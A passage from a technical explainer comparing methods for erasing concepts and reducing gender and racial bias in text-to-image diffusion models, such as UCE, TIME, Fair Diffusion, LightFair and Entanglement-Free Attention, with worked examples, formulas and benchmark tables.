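TIME moves the edited embedding only halfway and also disturbs the second one. A smaller λ would complete the edit but make the disturbance worse, because under TIME the second embedding always moves 0.6 times as far as the edited one. UCE meets both requirements exactly, but it shifts the unlisted neighbour nearly as much as TIME does, and it shifts (0, 1), which TIME does not move, by even more.

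The reason is easier to see if the solution for a single edit is written as a change to the old matrix. Let N be the matrix that the formula inverts. Then

$$W = W_0 + (v^* - W_0 c)\,c^\top N^{-1}$$

so every embedding x moves in the same direction, towards the target, and only the amount cᵀN⁻¹x differs. (It can be negative, which means a move the opposite way.) In the example this amount is 0.5x₁ for TIME, which depends only on how much x overlaps with the edited embedding. For UCE it is x₁ − 0.75x₂. That is zero for the preserved embedding, but only because the formula subtracts something proportional to x₂, and the subtraction affects every other embedding that has a second coordinate.

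Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, because two requirements already determine the whole matrix. With 768 dimensions there is far more freedom, and the general penalty limits changes in directions that no edit needs. But the penalty also means real UCE edits only approximately meet their targets. With a light penalty of 0.1 added to the example, the edited embedding maps to (0.13, 0.87) and the preserved one shifts to (0.53, 0.87).

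A longer list does not fix everything either. If the neighbour (0.8, 0.6) joins the list and the penalty is again zero, the matrix has to meet three requirements but can satisfy only two exactly, so least squares spreads the error among them. The neighbour now moves to (0.59, 0.81), which is better than before, but (0.6, 0.8), which previously stayed put, moves to (0.76, 0.64).

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, comparing UCE to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line need not pass through any of them. They also prove that if a preserved embedding overlaps with the edited one by a fraction μ, measured in coordinates rescaled by N, its output moves at least μ times as far as the edited one's.

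Their alternative is to make preservation a strict condition. They allow only changes that leave the output of every listed concept exactly as it was, and find the best edit among those. For a single concept, the solution uses only c_⊥, the part of the edited embedding that is perpendicular to everything on the list:

$$W = W_0 + (v^* - W_0 c)\,\frac{c_\perp^\top}{\lVert c_\perp \rVert^2}$$

In the original two-dimensional example, this gives the same matrix as UCE. Protecting a listed concept exactly requires a larger change to the matrix the more closely that concept resembles the edited one, because c_⊥ becomes shorter. With a closer preserved embedding, (0.8, 0.6), the embedding (0, 1) would have moved 1.33 times as far as the edited embedding, instead of 0.75 times. If the listed concepts together cover every dimension, c_⊥ is zero and no edit is possible.

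### One formula, three kinds of edit

The formula does not determine the target v*, which lets Gandikota and colleagues treat erasing, moderating and debiasing as the same calculation with different targets.

| Goal | Target v* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | W₀c_*, the output for a replacement concept | An artist's name gets the output for "art" |
| Moderating | W₀c₀, the output for an empty prompt | "Nudity" gets the output for no text at all |
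| Debiasing | W₀(c + α₁a₁ + … + α_p a_p), the concept's own output plus adjustable amounts of each attribute | "Doctor" gets some extra "female" and some negative "male" |

Erasing and moderating are almost the same operation, since both redirect a phrase to something blander. This suppresses the target concept when a prompt uses that phrase, but does not remove it from the model. Debiasing keeps the concept and adjusts the attributes that appear with it. Its embeddings a₁ to a_p represent attribute words such as "male" and "female", or several racial groups, and the constants α set how much of each to add.

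The formula accepts any number of concepts, so a user can combine all three kinds of edit in one calculation. In one test, the researchers combined profession debiasing with style erasure and nudity moderation. The professions were somewhat less balanced than in a model edited only for gender, with an average deviation of 0.27 versus 0.22 on the scale explained below.

### Finding the right amount of push

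Erasing uses a target that is fixed in advance, but debiasing requires finding the values of α that give the desired mix. These values can't be determined from the embeddings.

TIME has no α, so Orgad and colleagues used the penalty λ instead. With "A CEO" as the source prompt and "A female CEO" as the destination, they wanted the edit to stop partway, which would have been a failure in the blue roses example. They searched for a separate λ for each profession, so that prompts such as "A photo of a CEO" would give roughly equal numbers of men and women. The values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks.

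A simple model, not from either paper, shows why a single setting can't suit every profession. Suppose each random start gives a picture a score drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the picture shows a woman if the score is above zero. A profession with 4% women, like CEO in the TIME experiments, then has an average score of −1.75, and an edit that adds 1.75 brings it to 50%. The same edit would take lawyers from 29% women to about 88%.

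The edits also interfere with one another. When Orgad and colleagues edited a model to show more women as software developers, the share of women among CEOs rose too. Professions with the same stereotypical gender affected each other most. Editing all the professions at once with a single λ gave much worse results than editing one at a time.

UCE deals with both problems by working in rounds:

1. Generate validation pictures for each profession still on the edit list, and have CLIP sort them by the attribute.
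2. If every share is within 5 percentage points of the desired one, move the profession from the edit list to the preservation list.
3. For each remaining profession, set every α to a step size η times the gap between the desired share and the current one.
4. Compute new key and value matrices with the UCE formula, starting from the weights that the last round produced.
5. Repeat until the edit list is empty.

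If 6% of the CEO pictures show women, for example, the gap is +0.44 for "female" and −0.44 for "male". The target becomes the output for c + 0.44η(a_female − a_male), and the next round measures how much that helped. (The published pseudocode subtracts the shares in the opposite order, which would make the skew worse unless η is negative.)

Moving finished professions to the preservation list avoids generating more validation pictures for them and protects them from later edits. The protection is approximate because it is a term in a least-squares sum, and the procedure never measures a finished profession again, so any later drift goes uncorrected.

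### How balanced were the professions afterwards?

Both teams report the deviation from an even split, Δ = |p − 0.5| / 0.5, where p is the share of women. Δ is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the same apparent gender. A Δ of 0.22 means that the share of women is 39% or 61%.

In the TIME experiments, editing professions one at a time lowered the average deviation Δ from 0.57 to 0.28, while editing them all at once lowered it only to 0.48. The results varied widely by profession. The share of women rose from 4% to 35% for CEOs but fell only from 100% to 92% for nurses, and for teachers it overshot an even split, falling from 85% to 35%. Part of the remaining deviation is noise. When the researchers skipped the edit and put a random gender in each prompt, Δ was still 0.14, about what chance produces in samples of 40 pictures.

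Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on professions from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender stereotypes in language models, and generated 250 images for each profession. The table gives Δ for a few professions and their reported average for all 35.

| Profession | Original model | TIME | TIME plus preservation | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
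| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Cleaner | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **0.44** | **0.31** | **0.22** |

The third column separates the effects of UCE's two additions. The preservation list accounts for more than half of the improvement over plain TIME, and the adjustable attributes and tuning in rounds account for the rest. TIME with preservation came closer to balance than UCE for 14 of the 36 professions in the detailed results, but it also had several failures as bad as the one for cleaners, while UCE mostly avoided such failures.

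The comparison with TIME also depends on how many edits are made together. TIME's 0.44 is close to the 0.48 that Orgad and colleagues found when they edited everything at once, and far from their 0.28 for single edits. UCE's clearest advantage is in making many edits at once.

Three professions that the original model already drew with fairly equal numbers of men and women (clerk, writer and counselor) became less balanced under UCE. Only 10 of the 36 professions ended with a Δ of 0.10 or less, which is equivalent to the 5-point threshold in step 2 for two genders. Chance would add only about 0.05 with 250 pictures per profession, so it can't explain the average Δ of 0.22. One likely cause is drift after a profession was frozen, and small validation samples could be another.

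A bigger concern is that CLIP classified the images both during the tuning and in the final evaluation. If CLIP misclassified one woman in ten as a man, the tuning would continue until CLIP labeled 50% of the images as women. The real share would then be 56%, but the evaluation would show perfect balance. Because the tuning responds only to CLIP's labels, an edit could also change those labels without changing what people see.

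Other teams have since tested UCE with different classifiers and found much smaller effects on gender. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained separate classifiers and used 50 test occupations. UCE lowered gender bias from 0.67 to 0.59 on their measure, which equals Δ when there are two groups. In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) used FairFace to classify 500 pictures for each of four occupations. UCE lowered their discrepancy score, where lower is fairer, from 0.564 to 0.412.

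Two independent tests of UCE found reductions of 12% and 27%, where the original paper found 67%. The tests were not exact replications, because they used different prompts and occupations. Both teams were also comparing UCE with a method of their own, which gave them less reason to tune it carefully. Even so, the original figure probably overestimates how well UCE performs on new prompts with a different judge.

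Mansi and colleagues suggest that editing cross-attention may fall short because CLIP's embedding of "nurse" is already closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", and UCE doesn't change the text encoder. In principle the new matrices can compensate for this, at least for the exact embedding they were computed from. But the embedding of "nurse" changes with the words around it, so a correction fitted to one phrase may be weaker in another.

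There is less evidence on race. One advantage claimed for UCE is that it can handle more than two groups, and Gandikota and colleagues show pictures of professions that look more diverse after the edit. They judged this only by eye, because they considered automatic race classification too unreliable. That concern is reasonable, but step 1 of their procedure needs the racial shares in every round, and they describe using CLIP to measure them. The later tests did use classifiers, with conflicting results. Shen and colleagues found almost no change, from 0.42 to 0.40, while Mansi and colleagues found a large one, from 0.558 to 0.207.

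### A shifted average instead of a fresh draw

UCE and Fair Diffusion can both aim for half women and half men. Fair Diffusion picks a gender at random for each picture, with equal odds, and steers the image strongly toward it. UCE instead edits the model so that the word "CEO" gets one new key and one new value in each cross-attention layer, the same for every picture. Whether a man or a woman appears still depends on the random starting noise, but the edit changes how many starts lead to each, so that the split is about even.

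The mix is harder to control with UCE than with Fair Diffusion, where a user only has to change one probability. Changing the mix in UCE requires another search for suitable values of α, and a small error in the strength of the edit can change the mix a lot, as it did for teachers under TIME. The same prompt and seed will also always give the same person with UCE, which isn't true of Fair Diffusion.

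The edited model needs no lookup table or extra noise estimates when it generates images. It can also respond to the rest of the prompt. After Orgad and colleagues debiased "physician", the change carried over to surgeons and neurologists, but "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. The model also still followed most explicit requests for a gender. When they edited professions towards men, "a female" followed by the profession still produced women 99.7% of the time. Fair Diffusion needs written exceptions for such requests.

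Anyone who downloads the edited weights gets the correction by default, while Fair Diffusion works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. But the edit is only sure to stay intact until someone alters the weights again. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that gender edits weakened under all four kinds of further training it tested.

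## What other ways are there to balance who appears?

Fair Diffusion corrects the noise estimate and UCE corrects the cross-attention weights. Other methods add words to the prompt, alter its text embedding, guide a whole batch of pictures at once, or train part of the model towards a chosen mix of people. They differ in what someone has to prepare and in how closely a small set of pictures matches the chosen mix.

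### Adding words to the prompt

The simplest way to get five women and five men in ten pictures of a CEO is to ask for "a female CEO" five times and "a male CEO" five times. This works with any generator, needs no training and allows any ratio between groups. But a person or another program has to write a version of each request for every group and recognise which requests should stay as they are.

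Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) tried this in *FairImagen*, using Stable Diffusion 3 to generate 12 pictures for each of 100 occupations. They scored the mix from 0, where only one group appears, to 1, where all groups appear equally often. The unedited model's gender score was 0.167, equivalent to an average split of about 92 to 8. Naming a gender in each prompt raised it to 0.732, or about 63 to 37. Adding a general request, "Please avoid gender bias", raised it only to 0.292. The model treats the prompt as a description of one picture, so it has no obvious way to follow an instruction about many pictures.

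### Changing the text embedding

FairImagen, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, removes information about groups from the prompt's embedding. It starts from a small set of prompts with group labels, such as "a lady playing computer", and computes a projection matrix P from their embeddings:

$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\; -\mathrm{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma P) + \lambda \lVert BP \rVert_F^2$$

Σ is the covariance of the embeddings, and each row of B is one group's average direction. The first term preserves as much of the variation among the prompts as possible, and the second penalises any remaining difference between the groups. The program then replaces each new embedding x with PPᵀx. If there were only one unit-length group direction u, and the projection kept everything else, the result would be x − (uᵀx)u. Embeddings for "male CEO" and "female CEO" that differed only along u would become identical.

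A neutral embedding can produce neutral-looking people, such as a man with feminine features. FairImagen therefore adds a random push along a group's direction, with a size drawn from the values found in the training prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score reached 0.560, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28, and the race score rose from 0.193 to 0.389. Users can adjust the strength of the push and the number of dimensions that P keeps, but neither setting lets them specify a split such as 70/30.

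In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a small linear network that maps the embeddings into a less biased space, and they leave the rest of the model unchanged.

*LightFair* (2025) fine-tunes the text encoder, which makes it a weight edit. The researchers compared the embeddings of 80 occupations with the average CLIP embeddings of pictures of men and women in those jobs. Occupations whose embeddings were closer to one gender's average produced more skewed pictures. The training therefore moves the embedding of "CEO", for example, until it is equally close to both averages. The method needs a list of groups and occupations but no outside reference images, because the model generates the training pictures from prompts that name the group. Image generation uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the steps and the fine-tuned one after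 that.

*LightFair* includes a proof that equal distances give equal shares under certain assumptions. In practice, the average gap between the shares of men and women in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.30, still a split of about 65 to 35. For uneven targets, the method puts a different weight on each group's distance. The researchers aimed for 7:3 and 3:7 for doctors, whom the original model drew as men nine times out of ten. Someone has to tune the weights because they don't directly set the shares.

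A more recent method, described in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026), adjusts the embedding separately for each picture while the model is making it. At selected steps, the method estimates the finished picture, uses CLIP to compare it with texts such as "a male person" and "a female person", and changes the embedding to favour the desired text. This needs no training, but adds a CLIP comparison and an optimisation at each of those steps.

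### Independent draws and quotas

Fair Diffusion picks the gender for each picture independently, so small sets often come out uneven. With equal odds, ten pictures show exactly five women and five men only 25% of the time, and the split is 7 to 3 or more uneven 34% of the time. A quota that assigns five of the pictures to each gender gives an exact split every time if all the edits work. If each picture has a 10% chance of coming out as the other gender, the quota still gives an exact split 46% of the time, while independent draws stay at 25%.

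This affects test scores as well as users. With 12 pictures per occupation, independent draws with perfectly balanced odds would average only about 0.77 on the scale Fu and colleagues used.

*Debias Anything* uses quotas. The user describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of a young person", and adds a neutral one, "a photo of a person". SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, turns the sentences into embeddings. The difference between a group's embedding and the neutral one, scaled to length 1, is that group's direction Δ_k.

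The program also needs to know which group each unfinished picture resembles. SigLIP 2 learned from clean pictures and is unreliable on the blurred estimates available early in denoising, when attributes such as gender take shape. The researchers therefore train an adapter, a small network that reads the activations in the U-Net's bottleneck and predicts the SigLIP 2 embedding of the finished picture. Each generator needs one adapter, which then works for any attribute, and its training uses no labels. If m_i is the predicted embedding of picture i, the picture's score for group k is

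$$S_{ik} = \langle m_i, \Delta_k \rangle$$

The program assigns pictures to groups so that every quota is met and the total score is as high as possible. Suppose it has to make one picture for each of three age groups, and the scores are as follows:

| Picture | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Picture A has the highest score for "young", but giving it that place leaves a total of at most 0.53. Making A middle-aged, B young and C old gives 0.69, so the program chooses that. It then pushes each picture towards its assigned group:

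$$\tilde D(x_i) = D(x_i) + w\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_{x_i} S_{i\pi(i)}$$

D is the model's current estimate of the finished picture, which carries the same information as the noise estimate. σ is the noise level, w is the strength of the push, and π(i) is the group assigned to picture i. The program repeats the assignment at every guided step.

Debias Anything starts from the group each picture already resembles, so it avoids most of the needless swaps that Fair Diffusion's random choice can cause, such as turning a woman into a man and a man into a woman in the same batch.

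The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. They generated pictures in batches of 100 and aimed for equal shares. The table shows the discrepancy between the achieved and target shares, where lower is better. DiffLens uses labelled images to find and edit the model's internal features that represent an attribute. The scores for DiffLens and for fine-tuning, which the next subsection explains, come from the DiffLens paper.

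| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

Debias Anything is well behind the best methods on gender and age, but it is the only method compared that scores below 0.21 on all three attributes. A quota controls which way the program pushes each picture, but the push can fail. Male nurses, for example, remained hard to produce. The quotas also allow uneven shares, but the experiments did not test uneven shares.

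Batch methods don't suit a service where people request one picture at a time. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a memory that groups similar prompts and records who appeared in their earlier pictures. If most programmers so far have been men, the system steers the next picture towards showing a woman. A fine-tuned language model writes the pair of texts that defines the steering direction for each prompt. The method brings long-run shares closer to the target than independent draws do, but the service has to store embeddings of users' prompts, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy concern.

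### Training the model towards a chosen mix

Shen and colleagues, whose test of UCE is described in the previous section, also developed a method that fine-tunes the model with a distributional alignment loss. During training, the model generates a batch of pictures from an occupation prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group. The method then works out which pictures would have to change for the batch to match the target distribution, keeping the total change as small as possible.

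Suppose the classifier gives four faces probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being women, and the target is half women. The method uses many hypothetical random draws of four people from the target distribution. For each draw, it counts the women and labels that many faces "woman", starting with the face with the highest probability. At least one of the four people is a woman in 94% of draws, and at least two are in 69%. The first face therefore gets the target "woman" with a confidence of 0.94, and the second with 0.69. By the same reasoning, the third and fourth get "man" with 0.69 and 0.94.

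The loss compares the classifier's output h(x_i) with the resulting target y_i, but only for pictures whose confidence c_i reaches a threshold C:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge C]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\bigl(h(x_i), y_i\bigr)$$

N is the number of pictures and L_CE is the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. With a threshold of 0.6, the training in this example would mainly change the second face. Other terms in the full loss keep the pictures similar to the original model's and keep the faces realistic.

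Training has to carry the gradient of the loss back through about 20 denoising steps. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so the exact gradient grows out of control. Shen and colleagues make training stable by dropping the terms that link the steps and giving every step equal weight.

"Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness" mainly fine-tunes the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. This reduced the average gap between men and women from 0.67 to 0.23. With 60 pictures per prompt, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.10. Training just five artificial tokens placed in front of the prompt reduced the gap to 0.24.

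The target can be an uneven split. With a target of 25% older people in every occupation, the average came to 24.8%. The original model already averaged 20.2%, so the larger improvement was in consistency across prompts, where the standard deviation fell from 26 to 9 percentage points. Changing the target requires training again. Images are balanced as a batch only during training. Afterwards, each picture depends on its own random start, so a set of ten can still split 7 to 3 when the target is even.

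The table compares what each method needs.

| Method | What someone has to supply | Target shares | One picture or a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | A version of each request for every group | Any | Either |
| Fair Diffusion | A list of known biases, with instructions for each | Any | One picture |
| FairImagen | Example prompts with group labels | No direct control | One picture |
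| Fair Mapping | Training of a small network | Roughly equal | One picture |
| LightFair | Groups, occupations and fine-tuning | Uneven shares need tuning | One picture |
| Debias Anything | One adapter per generator and a sentence per group | Any | Batch |
| Fine-tuning | Classifiers trained on labelled faces, and fine-tuning | Any, chosen before training | Batch in training only |

### How does Fair Diffusion compare?

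In independent tests, Fair Diffusion does much worse than in its own paper. *LightFair* has the broadest comparison, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, six occupations and five rounds of 100 pictures per occupation. The share gap is the average difference between groups' shares, and the discrepancy also measures distance from equal shares. The quality gap is the difference between groups in how well their pictures match the prompt, as measured by CLIP. Lower is better in every column. ITI-GEN, one of the methods compared, learns additions to the prompt's embedding from reference images of each group.

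| Method | Gender share gap | Gender discrepancy | Gender quality gap | Race share gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.73 | 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.45 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| UCE | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| TIME | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.76 | 0.39 |
| Fair Mapping | 0.46 | 0.30 | 2.16 | 0.34 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1.27 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.22 | 2.31 | 0.20 |
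| LightFair | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

The methods' ranking depends on the measure. Fine-tuning does slightly better than ITI-GEN on the gender share gap but worse on discrepancy, and its quality gap is larger than the unedited model's. The order of UCE and Fair Diffusion also reverses between the first two columns.

The gap of 0.79 means a split of roughly 90 to 10. *LightFair* suggests that Fair Diffusion may have over-corrected, but that is hard to reconcile with how the method works, because strong steering with equal odds would bring the shares close to half. If the program made a separate draw for each picture, steering towards the rarer gender can have worked only about one time in five, far below the rate that the Fair Diffusion paper's results imply. Weaker settings or a single draw for a whole batch could explain the difference. The test therefore shows that the method is easy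 to run badly, but it is poor evidence of what Fair Diffusion can do when run as intended.

Kang and colleagues tested newer models with longer prompts that describe scenes from areas such as healthcare, finance and sport. Lower scores again mean less bias.

| Method | SD 2, gender | SD 2, race | SDXL, gender | SDXL, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.734 | 0.500 | 0.730 | 0.718 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.508 | 0.379 | 0.483 | 0.364 |
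| Fair Diffusion | 0.714 | 0.364 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.339 | 0.257 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| FairGen | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0.257 |

Fair Diffusion reduces bias in every column and beats adding words to the prompt in three of the four, but it barely changes gender in Stable Diffusion 2. It reduced gender bias by 2.7% on these prompts, compared with 34.5% on a benchmark of simpler occupation prompts. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to its fixed steering texts, which don't adapt to the prompt.

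The size of these scores is hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues define the score as the average distance between the actual and target shares. That distance can't exceed 0.5 when the target is 50%, yet several of the scores do. They also used only ten pictures per prompt. With so few pictures, a model that chose each one independently at the correct 50% rate would still score about 0.12 by chance under their formula. FairGen's memory can reduce this chance error.

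Fu and colleagues cite Fair Diffusion as a basis for their prompt-wording test, but that test only adds words to the prompt and uses no semantic guidance. The test's score of 0.732 therefore doesn't measure how well Fair Diffusion works.

Comparisons between the newest methods have problems too. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Kim and colleagues report a gender share gap of 0.26, compared with 0.33 for LightFair, and a race gap of 0.15, compared with 0.40. They appear to have copied the other methods' scores from *LightFair*, since the numbers are identical. This matters most for the quality gap. In their main table, their method reduces the gap for gender from 1.84 to 1.40, but in a separate experiment the unedited model scored 1.06 and their method 1.44, which would mean the method widened the gap.

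### Stronger guidance can change the mix

All of these methods run alongside ordinary classifier-free guidance, which can also change how often each group appears. *Debias Anything* cites *Stay Fair!* (2026), by Myeongsoo Kim and colleagues, as finding that demographic imbalance grows with the guidance scale.

A simplified calculation, not taken from either paper, shows how this can happen. If guidance exaggerated the prompt's effect on the odds of drawing a woman, as it does for the noise estimate, the odds would be

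$$O_s = O_0\left(\frac{O_1}{O_0}\right)^{s}$$

Here s is the guidance scale, O₀ is the odds without a prompt, and O₁ is the odds with the prompt when s = 1. The table shows the resulting share of women in two cases.

| Share without a prompt | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |

In the first row, guidance makes an existing skew worse. In the second, it upsets a balance that was exact at a scale of 1. Real guidance follows this formula only loosely, and at the usual scale of 7.5 the formula gives far more extreme shares than models produce. But the direction of the effect means a correction tuned at one scale may not work at another. Most of the tests in this section used a scale of 7 or 7.5, so they provide little evidence about other settings.

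StayFair, the method in *Stay Fair!*, aims to keep the groups fairly represented across guidance scales. In the simplified formula, each group's share stays constant only if it is the same with and without the prompt, because guidance otherwise exaggerates a difference between the groups. A correction that balances only the pictures made with a prompt would not meet that condition.

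## What else changes when a model is steered towards balance?

Most of the tests described so far count the women and men, or the members of each racial group, in the pictures. A method can score well on these tests and still make unintended changes.

### Backgrounds that change with the person

In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested UCE and Interpret Diffusion on the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Interpret Diffusion adds fixed vectors to the activations in the U-Net's bottleneck. The unedited model drew men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. Both methods produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the materials and architecture of the houses. Some of the new houses looked run-down, so the corrected pictures linked certain groups with poverty.

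The researchers call this attribute entanglement. It probably happens because the model learned the two attributes together. If its training pictures of Indian men more often showed poor housing, steering the model towards "Indian" also steers it towards that kind of housing.

Their remedy, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), leaves the model's weights alone and adds a term to some of the cross-attention layers. For each target attribute a, such as "female", a small network looks at the half-formed picture and predicts how much attention each position should pay to that attribute:

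$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\left[\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}},\; A_a(z)\right]\right)[V, V_a]$$

Here A_a(z) holds the predicted scores for the image features z, V_a holds the values computed from a text describing the attribute, and the square brackets place two matrices side by side. Suppose that at a position on the face, "firefighter" and "photo" have scores of 2 and 0, and the network gives "female" a score of 2. The weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, so "female" has a large effect there. If the network gives "female" a score of −6 at a position in the background, the weight of "female" is about 0.0003 and the output hardly changes.

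The network learns where to act from pictures that the model itself generated from prompts such as "a female person". A segmentation program marks the people in them with masks. Training then covers two situations:

- The prompt already matches the picture. A penalty pushes the added attention towards zero everywhere.
- The prompt contradicts the picture, for example "a male person" with a noisy picture of a woman. The network has to help the model recover the woman. Only errors inside the mask count, and a penalty discourages added attention outside it.

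The program needs no masks to generate images. As in Fair Diffusion, it picks an attribute at random for each picture, and a user can change the odds of each attribute.

Park and colleagues tested EFA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 36 occupations and 160 pictures for each. The table gives results for prompts that also name a setting, such as a carpenter in a workshop. Imbalance runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single group. In this test, LPIPS covers only the area outside the person, and lower is better. The DINO score compares the features of the two whole pictures, and higher means more similar. Concept Algebra is meant to change only the part of the model's representation that belongs to a chosen concept. Fine-tuning refers to Shen and colleagues' method.

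| Method | Gender imbalance | Gender LPIPS | Gender DINO | Race imbalance | Race LPIPS | Race DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.71 | – | – | 0.55 | – | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.69 | 0.185 | 0.834 | 0.58 | 0.189 | 0.841 |
| UCE | 0.49 | 0.220 | 0.747 | 0.41 | 0.189 | 0.801 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.161 | 0.857 | 0.37 | 0.226 | 0.771 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.321 | 0.618 | 0.23 | 0.334 | 0.584 |
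| EFA | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.958 |

A third measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the backgrounds pixel by pixel, and higher is better. For gender, it was 14.0 decibels for Interpret Diffusion, 16.7 for Concept Algebra, 16.8 for UCE, 19.3 for fine-tuning and 29.7 for EFA. The gap of about 10 decibels between EFA and fine-tuning means that EFA's squared error was roughly a tenth as large.

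Fair Diffusion is not among the baselines, so these results don't show how well it preserves the background.

The older methods mostly trade balance against preservation. Interpret Diffusion came closest to equal shares but changed the images most, while Concept Algebra barely corrected the imbalance. Giving Concept Algebra explicit texts for "female person" and "male person" cut its gender imbalance from 0.69 to 0.02 but raised its LPIPS from 0.185 to 0.240. EFA largely avoids this trade-off, only partly because of its masks. On simpler prompts without a setting, training EFA without masks raised its LPIPS from 0.041 to 0.056, still about half the best baseline's 0.117.

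UCE's corrections also seem to carry over less well to prompts with extra words. In the table, gender imbalance with UCE was 0.34 on the simpler prompts and 0.49 on those with a setting, while the unedited model scored 0.71 on both.

These measures register any change to the background, including harmless ones, and don't compare the changes across racial groups, so they don't show that the houses became poorer. The link with poverty is plausible, but it rests on example pictures from one prompt. A proper test would have people rate the houses without seeing the men.

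Some corrections also affect pictures without people. The researchers generated pictures from 14,926 captions of scenes with nobody in them and computed the FID between each corrected model's pictures and the original model's. Ideally, it would be close to zero. After a gender correction, the FID was 11.65 for UCE, 15.78 for Interpret Diffusion, 1.92 for fine-tuning and 0.23 for EFA. Fair Diffusion should leave nearly all such pictures unchanged, because it only acts when a prompt contains a listed concept.

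### Correcting one attribute can skew another

Attributes of people are also entangled with each other. Gandikota and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of several short prompts. Men appeared in 48% of the pictures for "a black person" and 96% of those for "a native american person", a difference far too large to be chance.

The overall share of men is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by how often each group appears. Suppose a model draws no Native American people, and half the people it draws are men. If Native American people are raised to 20% of the output, 96% of them are men, and nothing else changes, the overall share of men rises to 0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 59%, so the gender mix becomes less even as the racial mix becomes more even.

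Adding a single word to a prompt can also shift the gender balance. In one test, "person" produced 50% men, but "successful person" produced 88%. A correction tuned on "a photo of a doctor" might therefore fail on "a photo of a successful doctor".

In *Mitigate One, Skew Another*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used ITI-GEN to correct Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 26 occupation prompts. They corrected eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, disability and clothing. The correction usually worked on its target, but in over 29% of cases it made the bias in another attribute worse. This figure doesn't measure how much worse the other attributes got.

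To predict these effects, they built a tool called BiasConnect. It generates pictures from prompts that name each value of an attribute x, such as "male" and "female", and pools them in equal numbers to imitate a perfect correction. A vision-language model then labels the other attributes. For each attribute y, the tool compares the distance from the desired mix before and after:

$$\mathrm{IS}_{xy} = w_y^{\text{before}} - w_y^{\text{after}}$$

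Both distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative score means that correcting x makes y worse. Correcting ethnicity in images of athletes scored −0.40 for gender, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. If the target is half men and half women, a shift from 60% to 80% men would give that score. Correcting one attribute can also improve another. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, making librarians' clothing more varied also made their emotions more varied, with a score of 0.31. But in Flux, another recent generator, making musicians more diverse in gender skewed their ages.

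The predictions correlated at 0.65 with what happened after real corrections, so they account for about 42% of the variation. They are useful for deciding what to check, but they can't replace checking.

*Debias Anything* found a similar effect in a model that generates only faces. When d'Audiffret and colleagues steered it towards an equal number of people with and without glasses, the gender split went from about 57/43 to about 74/26 at the strongest setting.

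One solution is to balance combinations of attributes. EFA can draw from the eight combinations of two genders and four racial groups, which reduced the imbalance across all eight from 0.50 to 0.05 on prompts with a setting. But the background also changed more, with an LPIPS of 0.080 compared with 0.049 for gender alone. Adding two age groups doubles the number of combinations to sixteen, so a set of ten pictures can't include them all.

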